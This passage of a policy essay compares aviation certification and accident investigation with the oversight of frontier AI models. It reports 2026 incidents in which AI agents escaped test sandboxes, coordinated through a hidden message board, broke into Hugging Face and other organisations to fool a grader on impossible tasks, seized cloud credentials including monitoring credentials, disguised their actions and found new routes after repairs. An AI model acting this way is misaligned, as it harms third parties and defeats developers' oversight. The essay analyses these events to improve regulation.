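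This sounds worse than it is, because an agency can review several models at once. Suppose that five developers each submit a model every 60 days. The average number under review is the number of developers multiplied by the length of a review and divided by the interval between submissions:

- 30-day reviews: 5 × 30 ÷ 60 = 2.5 models
- 60-day reviews: 5 × 60 ÷ 60 = 5 models
- five-year reviews: 5 × 1,826 ÷ 60 ≈ 152 models

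A competent agency could probably review two or three models at a time, or even five. If a 60-day review applied to every developer, it wouldn't shorten a model's time on the market, because the model's replacement would also arrive 60 days later. Users would get each model about two months later than they otherwise would, which is a real but fairly modest drawback.

The harder problem is that an evaluator can run established tests in 30 days but may need much longer to work out what a strange result means, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

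### How aircraft avoid starting from scratch

Aviation has a shortcut for certifying new versions of an aircraft. Under the changed product rule (section 21.101 of the US regulations), a manufacturer can amend an existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX and is doing for the 777-9.

A changed aircraft normally has to meet the rules in force when the company applies for the change. But the company can follow older rules if the change isn't "significant", for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA has to agree to the use of older rules, according to a Federal Register notice about the MAX 10.

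A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA considers each change together with earlier relevant ones, which makes it harder to get a big redesign approved as a series of small changes. If the redesign is so extensive that engineers would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

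The shortcut saves work because engineers can trace what a change affects. A longer fuselage alters the loads on the structure and may make an alarm harder to hear, so they recheck both, but they don't have to recheck an unchanged radio. The MAX 10 and the 777-9 both took this route, and their certification was still slow. The shortcut can also hide risks, and the software involved in the two MAX crashes was part of an amended design.

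AI developers can't divide a model up like this. Further training can change any of the parameters, and a new version may turn out less honest than the last, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, so a reviewer can't safely leave any part out.

The reviewer therefore has to repeat the tests on each new version, including tests of abilities the developer didn't mean to change. This is easier than retesting an aircraft, because a computer can run thousands of automated tests overnight. Human experts are the main expense, since they might spend days looking for a way around the safeguards. An agency could run the automated tests on every version and send in the experts only when the results had changed by more than an agreed amount.

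### When does an update become a new model?

That agreed amount would serve the same purpose as "significant" in the aviation rule. The obvious alternative is to use a compute threshold again, as the European Commission did in its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

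For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25. A small fine-tuning job, which trains the model further on selected examples, might use 10^20, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Yet a small job can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Other changes use no training compute.

| Change to an approved model | Training compute | Over the EU's one-third line? | How it could alter the risk |
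|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | Tiny | No | The model may stop refusing dangerous requests |
| A long new run of reinforcement learning | Possibly very large | Only if it exceeds a third of the original | The model may gain abilities that nobody has tested |
| New tools, such as a browser or a command line | None | No | The model can act on other people's computers |
| More inference compute, so the model works longer on each answer | None | No | The model may solve problems that it used to fail |

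The Commission designed its test to decide when a second company becomes responsible for a model. The test is reasonable for that purpose, because it spares thousands of small businesses that responsibility when they fine-tune models for customer service. But it would miss three of the four cases in the table if regulators used it to judge whether the risk has changed.

The part of the aviation rule about assumptions is more useful here. A developer might win approval by arguing that its model can't plan a cyberattack without expert help, assuming that the model has no access to a command line and spends at most ten minutes on a task. If the developer then gives the model a command line or lets it work for ten hours, an assumption no longer holds and the model needs a new review, even though its parameters haven't changed. The approval would have to list the assumptions so that the developer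 and the reviewer could tell when one no longer held.

The reviewer should also compare each version with the last one that had a full review. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability at its full review, and a rise of 10 points triggers another full review. If the next three versions score 48, 56 and 64, each is only 8 points above the one before, but the third is 24 points above the only version that experts have examined closely.

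Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would define which modifications are "substantial" enough to trigger a new review. A definition based on compute would be easy to check but would miss the addition of new tools. If every change counted, the NSA would spend its time on minor updates, and many models would be released because their 30-day review periods had expired.

### Before the model is released

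A prototype aircraft needs permission to fly long before it has a type certificate. The FAA gives that permission through an experimental certificate. The aircraft generally can't carry passengers or cargo for payment, and test flights must be over open water or thinly populated areas. The FAA relies on Boeing's own staff for much of its certification work, but it says staff at such companies need its written approval before they issue an experimental certificate.

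AI developers mostly don't need such permission. Their staff use unreleased models to write code and do research, often with access to the company's own systems. Unreleased models caused several of the security breaches of 2026 during testing or training, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent those breaches.

Waiting also hurts an aircraft manufacturer more than it hurts an AI developer. Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s that Boeing could not deliver, according to KJZZ, and an undelivered airliner is of little use to Boeing. An unreleased model is useful to the company that trained it, especially if it can help build the next one. If release became much harder while internal use stayed unregulated, developers might keep their most capable models to themselves for longer. The public would then be at risk from accidents with models that no outsider had examined.

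An AI equivalent of the experimental certificate would take effect when a developer first gives a new model tools or network access. It could require the developer to keep the model in a sandbox, limit which employees may use it, monitor what it does and report any escape. The developer wouldn't have to prove that the model was safe for the public, just as a test pilot can fly a prototype before it has been shown to be safe for passengers.

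Enforcing this would be difficult because people can't see a model running in a data centre the way they can see a test flight. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use first among its main challenges. It recommends better methods for tracking and detecting large uses of computing power, and stronger protection for employees who report violations. Many employees at an AI company would know that a model was in use, so protecting those who report violations might be the quicker measure to put into practice.

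### Approve the company, the stages or the pace

One way to keep up is to approve the developer and let it release models under its own procedures. Aviation regulators approve organisations as well as products, and the FAA recently tested a sensible way to decide how far to trust one. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, the quality findings were comparable whoever issued the certificates, so the FAA (2026) handed the job back to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

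An AI agency could run its own review alongside the developer's and compare what the two teams found. But Boeing builds hundreds of aircraft a year to a few approved designs, while a developer releases a handful of major models, each different from the last. If the developer missed nothing serious in five parallel reviews, the agency could be 95 per cent confident only that it misses a serious problem less than 45 per cent of the time. (A company that misses 45 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through five reviews without a miss, since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05.)

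Approving the developer makes more sense for things that change little between models, such as data centre security, incident handling and rules for internal use. It can't establish that a particular model is safe. In aviation, too, approving the company doesn't replace the type certificate.

Reviewing a model in stages would spread the work over the months when the developer is training and testing it. The FAA recently added a stage for air taxis and other electric aircraft. Under its eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, companies and local governments fly real missions before the aircraft have type certificates, in eight projects that now cover 28 states. AIN reports that the first mission, in July 2026, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore, and that companies sold no air taxi tickets that year. The FAA intends to use what the teams learn to write its rules.

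A model could likewise go first to the developer's own staff, then to a few hundred vetted organisations and then to everyone. Each stage would give reviewers some evidence from real use that pre-release tests can't supply, and by the final stage they might have only a few questions left. These limits are harder to maintain than those on an aircraft, because a model can be copied or used to attack a distant city. Even so, a hosted model with a few hundred known customers is fairly easy to withdraw, and the developer can find out what each customer did with it.

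The third possibility is to slow releases. Developers could release one major model a year, with three months for review, and users would have time to discover its faults before the next one arrived. Critics usually object that foreign competitors would catch up. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four, so a 60-day delay alone would not close the gap, unless the gap has narrowed since.

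But slower releases wouldn't necessarily slow development. A developer that had to wait a year between releases could still train and use five new models internally, and the one it submitted would be a much bigger step from the last approved version, so reviewers would have more time but a harder job. Restrictions would therefore help most if they also covered training or internal use, which is a far more drastic policy than a waiting period before release.

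A fixed waiting period would also hold up repairs. If a developer finds that a simple trick gets past a model's safeguards, it should fix the model that day and notify the agency, which can check the new version afterwards. The exception for repairs has to be narrow, or developers would describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes.

For now, staged review looks most promising, combined with a developer licence that covers internal use. The agency would run automated tests on every version and do a full review when the scores or the assumptions had changed enough. If the agency couldn't finish a full review in time, the model could stay limited to its vetted customers until the review was done. Developers would then face delays mainly when reviewers didn't yet understand what they had built.

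## Does learning from failures require failures that are visible and traceable?

Reviews before release miss problems in both aircraft and AI models. Airlines owe much of their safety record to what happens after a crash, when investigators find out what went wrong and manufacturers, airlines or regulators change the aircraft, the training or the rules. This works only if people notice the event, recognise it as a failure, trace it to a cause and, after making a change, check that it worked. If any step fails, the same accident can happen again.

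### From wreckage to a new chart

An airliner crash is almost impossible to miss, because people are waiting for the aircraft at its destination and it leaves wreckage. US rules also define an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers substantial damage, from when the first person boards intending to fly until everyone has got off. The operator must notify the NTSB immediately, whether or not it thinks anybody made a mistake.

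Investigators can then use recordings of the instrument readings and cockpit voices, and the aircraft has a known operator with records of its maintenance and its pilots' training. If the cause lies in the design, the regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type. Those aircraft keep flying, so people tend to notice if the repair doesn't work.

The process of learning from failure worked quickly after an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. The jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people on both aircraft died. Homendy (2026) sets out the analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Investigators learned part of the explanation from the helicopter's voice recorder. The controller had said that the jet was circling to a different runway, but poor reception cut out the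 word "circling". When he later told the crew to pass behind the jet, somebody in the helicopter was pressing the microphone key, which blocked most of the instruction. Investigators also worked out that a helicopter flying at the route's recommended maximum height of 200 feet over the eastern shore of the Potomac would pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway.

The NTSB published two urgent recommendations on 11 March, 41 days after the crash. Three days later, the FAA removed that stretch of the helicopter route from its charts. The NTSB recorded that the FAA had done more than the first recommendation required. It kept the second, which was for a replacement route, open until the FAA finished the work. The FAA also looked for similar conflicts at other airports, though its published analysis left out Reagan National.

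### The warnings before the collision

The danger had been visible for years. Homendy lists several sources of data that recorded it:

- Pilots filed 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.
- Radar data showed 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on one of two routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane.
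- Collision-avoidance systems near the airport ordered pilots to climb or descend about 15 times a month.
- An FAA system that automatically flags risky traffic produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff did not class any of them as a near midair collision.

Controllers there had noticed the danger too. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet close to the same spot in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the route, and they made further proposals in later years. Members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they didn't adopt the proposals. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it uses that word for places on the ground.

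Most of the failures came at the second step, recognition. FAA staff who reviewed the automatic reports mainly checked whether anybody had broken a rule, rather than how close the aircraft had come to colliding. The FAA had no objective definition of "too close", and the NTSB has now asked it to write one. Helicopter crews often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how routinely they flew above the permitted height, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

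Years without a collision probably made this worse. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to spot aeroplanes and keep clear of them, and this had always worked. They described a routine "make it work" attitude to heavy traffic. People came to see close calls that ended safely as normal, when they could have treated each one as evidence of danger.

Visible failures are necessary for learning, but they are not enough. Controllers had tried for more than a decade to get the route changed, and the FAA did not change it until 44 days after the crash. The NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations.

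### How long the AI breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

AI developers also had a series of failures in 2026, most of them during tests of hacking ability. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's longer technical report on the same incident, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

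| Event | Happened | Noticed by the developer | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages, then reach the internet, during training | 12 and 26 May | Late May, by one internal team | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents take over part of its own cloud systems | 13–19 July | 19 July | By 26 August |
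| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |

An AI breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June likewise became public only in September.

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but didn't name the system's operator. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. It linked its own agents to the break-in only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation.

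Anthropic had full transcripts of its tests but didn't look through them for breaches until OpenAI's disclosure. It then reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and found all three incidents within about a day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Two of the three organisations hadn't realised that anyone had broken in, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. If each incident took up one run, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of coming across any of them:

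1,000 × 3 ÷ 141,000 ≈ 0.02

A developer that keeps good records can still miss a serious failure unless it searches nearly all of them. Computers can do most of that searching, so this is one of the easier problems to fix.

Recognition was harder. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. OpenAI traced it to agents that were using a software server as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The test, ExploitGym, has agents attack software, so signs of an attack were not surprising in themselves, which makes the decision easier to understand.

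As at Reagan National, different people held different pieces of the evidence. An internal team had seen an agent use the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't understand the board's significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now drawing up severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate. These levels would partly serve the purpose that the legal definition of an accident serves in aviation, although other developers can set different thresholds.

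### What METR found at Hugging Face

The nearest thing to a crash investigation came from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and how they behave. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, which cockpit recorders do not capture for pilots.

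OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

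Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as a correct answer. But they had read the published description of the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got the code. They organised themselves into projects to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the codes they already had.

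As a causal account, this compares well with an accident report. It identifies impossible tasks, a server that all the agents shared and a very persistent model, and an engineer can do something about each of them. But the investigation had weaknesses that an NTSB inquiry normally doesn't:

- The agents tried to tamper with the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else, though all the cases found were small experiments. The investigators saw no agent successfully rewrite its records afterwards, but couldn't rule it out.
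- There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes that the researchers sometimes didn't catch for a while.
- OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report.
- The investigation left out the earlier training incidents and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

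Aviation investigators don't always get the information they want either. Homendy complains that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand it over, sometimes after agreeing to.

Leaving out the training may matter most, because the deeper cause probably lies there. METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded some of these attempts. It says only that this may have contributed to the attack. An engineer can recognise metal fatigue by examining a broken bolt under a microscope, but there is no comparable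 way yet to examine a model and find out what it learned from its training.

### A repair that lasted less than two days

AI developers can sometimes act on a lesson faster than airlines can. A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, while airlines may need months to carry out an airworthiness directive across a fleet.

But a model can also get round a repair. After the server failure in July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and brought a new server online early on 6 July. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet by a different route, and they set up a new message board the same day. Unlike a crack in a wing, these agents could search for another way out, and they still had impossible tasks and the habit of searching.

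A lasting fix therefore has to change both the model's behaviour and its surroundings. But a model with a different training history may behave differently, so a lesson from one model applies only loosely to the next. OpenAI locked away the research model that drove the attack, but it must still prevent the same behaviour in models that don't yet exist, whereas the FAA only had to change the chart for a route it already knew.

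Checking the fix is difficult for the same reason. In its technical report, OpenAI says that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, and that current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Both results are useful, but OpenAI produced them itself. It also used hindsight from the investigation to make its reviews better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor that catches a known case may still miss the next one.

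### Harms that leave no wreckage

All these breaches left logs, and somebody could eventually name the developer. Many harms from AI will be much harder to see.

Suppose 100 million people use a model for health questions, and 100,000 of them would get a certain serious illness this year anyway. If the model's advice causes one extra case for every 100,000 users, it harms 1,000 people. But a doctor who saw any one of the 101,000 patients would be right to think the model probably didn't cause the illness.

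Statistics would not easily reveal the flaw's effect. The developer could give the flawed version to a random half of the users, which an airline could not do with a suspect wing. On average, that half would have 50,500 cases and the other half 50,000. But chance typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 300 cases (the square root of 100,500 is 317), so a difference of 500 would not be convincing. A larger effect would be clear, but only if the developer had access to the users' medical records, which are much harder to get than data on how long people talk to the model.

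Misuse can be hard to trace. A criminal might use one model to write a deceptive email and another to adapt malicious code, buy a stolen password and then attack a company that hasn't updated its software. The Washington collision also had many causes, but investigators could identify both aircraft and everyone who had spoken to them. A criminal doesn't report the incident or hand over the transcripts, and if the model is open-weight, its developer may have no record of the conversation. Even Hugging Face, which specialises in AI, could at first tell only that an AI system had attacked it. The full explanation emerged after OpenAI found the rest of the evidence and came forward.

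Investigators would also have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the model. The NTSB can sometimes test such questions. It simulated the Washington collision with a better traffic display and found that the jet's pilots would have received a warning 59 seconds before impact. Investigators have no similar way to find out what a criminal would have managed with a search engine and more time.

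Some mistakes cause no trouble until long afterwards. A model may leave a security hole in a company's software that nobody discovers for three years. By then, the company may not know whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line, let alone which version of the model, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. The aviation industry records important parts by serial number so that investigators can trace a failure back to the factory. A company could label code written by AI in the same way, but a patient who follows a chatbot's advice keeps no such record.

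A regulator that counted only reported incidents would get a distorted picture. Dramatic break-ins during tests would dominate its figures because they leave logs at companies that employ security teams. The regulator might focus mostly on these break-ins, even if bad advice and hidden mistakes were doing more damage.

### Accidents that allow no second attempt

Learning from accidents, as aviation does, requires that the world can bear the first one. The two Comets that broke up in 1954 killed 56 people, and engineers applied what they learned to later jets. This is a terrible way to learn, but the harm from each crash is limited to the people on board and perhaps some on the ground.

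An engineered virus would not be limited in this way. If a model helped someone release one, investigators might well survive to explain what went wrong, but millions of people could die. No sensible policy could rely on a series of such events to improve safeguards. If the worst fears about AI came true and humanity lost its future, nobody could learn from the failure.

An AI system that people could no longer control would break the loop at a different step, because they might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to change it. The events of 19 July are a small indication of how that could begin. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored its network. OpenAI's staff still stopped the runs, but a more capable system with the same access might have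 disabled the monitoring first.

Learning from accidents does not work for dangers like these. Safety has to come from evidence gathered beforehand, even though the methods for producing it are much weaker for AI than for aircraft.

### Near misses and tests as substitutes

A good reply is that companies can learn without waiting for a catastrophe. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and the company learned a lot from it with fairly little harm done. The incident also prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, where it found failures of its own.

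Controlled tests can go further, because researchers can create the dangerous situation and repeat it. In simulations of the Washington collision, the NTSB modified a newer collision-avoidance system so that it could give the jet's pilots instructions down to a height of 300 feet. The risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90 per cent. A developer can likewise give thousands of copies of a model an impossible task, before and after a change to its training, and count how many try to cheat.

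How much we can learn from near misses depends on the danger. When a helicopter passes within 500 feet of a jet, it is obvious that a slightly different course could have caused a collision. When agents escape from a sandbox, we similarly learn something about how a worse escape might happen. But it is less clear what a near miss for an engineered pandemic would look like. A group that gets some help from a model and then gives up in the laboratory won't report the attempt. Tests of a model's biological knowledge can help estimate how much it could help such a group, but they don't account for the group's skill, patience or luck.

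Test results can also be misleading, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Testing carries risks too, and the Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during tests that were supposed to be contained. Developers switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, so the most informative tests can be among the most dangerous.

Near misses help only if people act on them in time. The FAA had more than 11 years between the 2013 near miss and the collision. OpenAI had 46 days between its agents' first unauthorised use of the internet through the software server and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

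## Can AI copy aviation's accident investigators and confidential reports?

Other AI developers learned of the warnings inside OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face, so until then they had no particular reason to look for the same trouble in their own systems. American aviation has three ways to pass on such warnings. The NTSB investigates accidents, NASA collects confidential reports from people who work in aviation, and airlines pool data from their flights. All three depend on limits on how the information may be used, and the AI versions proposed in 2026 mostly lack those limits.

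### Investigators with no decision to defend

The US government took almost 50 years to separate accident investigation from regulation. The Commerce Department, which also certified aircraft, began investigating crashes in 1926. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 but put it inside the new Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress moved it out of the department in 1974 because accidents may reveal failings in the department's own work.

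The NTSB has about 400 employees and five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It can't fine an airline for causing a crash. But under the U.S. Code, a person who breaks the rules of the investigation faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly hides part of the wreckage can go to prison for up to ten years.

The same law bars the use of any part of the Board's accident report in a suit for damages. The bar covers the NTSB's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) explains that courts may admit the investigators' factual reports. A family suing an airline can use the measurements from the wreckage but needs its own expert to interpret them. This lets the NTSB name a cause without deciding who is liable, and the airline can't use the investigation to keep the facts out of court.

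This makes it easier for the NTSB to work with the companies whose products crashed. The NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions join an investigation as "parties" if they have expertise that it needs. They help to gather facts, and under the NTSB's form for parties, they may not withhold anything relevant. The NTSB then does the analysis alone, so a manufacturer's engineers can explain how a valve works but don't decide whether it caused the crash.

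The NTSB counts 82 per cent of its more than 12,700 closed recommendations as implemented, a good result for an agency that can't require anyone to adopt them.

### Protection for the pilot who made the mistake

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

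The FAA set up a reporting programme the following April and soon asked NASA to run it, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report:

1. A pilot who has, say, strayed from an assigned altitude sends NASA an account of what happened.
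2. NASA checks whether the account concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still in it.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the pilot, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes other details that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes what it learns from the reports.

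The FAA may still discover the mistake another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, incompetence or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The pilot can use the receipt to prove that a report exists without the FAA reading it. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

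### Data that airlines can't use against each other

The third institution is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, or ASIAS, which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007. ASIAS's *About* attributes the airlines' trust to a guarantee that participants would use sensitive data only to advance safety. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed. An FAA rule also protects voluntarily submitted safety information from disclosure (FAA, 2022). An airline whose pilots often approach one airport too fast can find out whether other airlines' pilots do the same, without giving competitors information they could use in their advertising.

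AI's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members exchange information about jailbreaks, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. It has no role in mandatory incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides the Forum presented at a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards institute, warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. An engineer may hesitate to ask a rival's security team about a strange log if the question could later be used as evidence of when the engineer's own company discovered an incident.

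Removing names also protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. After July 2026, a report about agents that escaped from a hacking test and attacked a model-sharing platform would have identified OpenAI without naming it. An AI exchange therefore needs firmer rules about how regulators, rivals and courts may use a report.

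### SAFE asks for candour without protection

Two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

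Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. A developer couldn't avoid reporting on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

A member would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible and exposed customers within 72 hours. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend security controls to everyone.

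But SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that admits a mistake. *Flight recorders without immunity*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It points out that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the logs a company preserves for SAFE. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. That isn't strong evidence, since agreeing to the idea has no consequences for a company until it has something embarrassing to report. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known breaches, aren't members of the alliance.

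SAFE's supporters cite ASRS as their model, but the draft combines two jobs that aviation keeps separate. ASRS takes written accounts from individuals and sends accidents elsewhere. SAFE would take confidential accounts of near misses as well as the full evidence from real break-ins, and its members would have to describe some of those break-ins publicly. A company that reports a near miss in confidence needs to know that its report won't help start an accident investigation. SAFE might get more candid reports if it handled only near misses and left break-ins to an investigator.

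### A board that a president can empty

The US government has already tried an NTSB for computer security. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for review boards modelled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were officials and industry experts with other jobs, and it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. Even so, it concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to US officials' email.

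In January 2025, DHS dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which Congress never enacted, would have established the board by law but still kept it inside the department.

A board established by statute outside the department would be better, but a statute now protects board members less than it used to. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chair, in May 2025, and Todd Inman, the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, which he denies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct*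 (2026).

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Alabama Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On 31 October, a federal judge applied the same reasoning to the NTSB and dismissed Brown's lawsuit. She acknowledged that his removal had violated the statute but found that the Constitution allowed the president to remove him anyway (RedState, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, 2026).

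Unless a higher court disagrees, Congress probably can't stop the president from firing members of an AI board. It can still give the board its own budget, career investigators and a duty to publish the facts of every case. Those measures would make interference harder to hide, though they wouldn't prevent it.

Two bills from autumn 2026 would create such a board. Democratic Senator Ed Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. AI companies now largely investigate their own breaches, which critics consider a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Markey's five-member board would be separate from any regulator, could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov reports that it would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses,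 open to individuals and organisations.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, the department that removed all the members of the last board. The new board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. CISA also helps to defend federal networks, so its own work could be among the causes of a breach.

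News summaries of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on how it would limit liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* goes further, reporting that nobody would face liability based on the findings. A report that assigns no liability can still help a plaintiff in court. If Congress wants companies to cooperate as they do with the NTSB, it should copy the explicit bar on using the NTSB's analysis in damages suits and leave the facts available.

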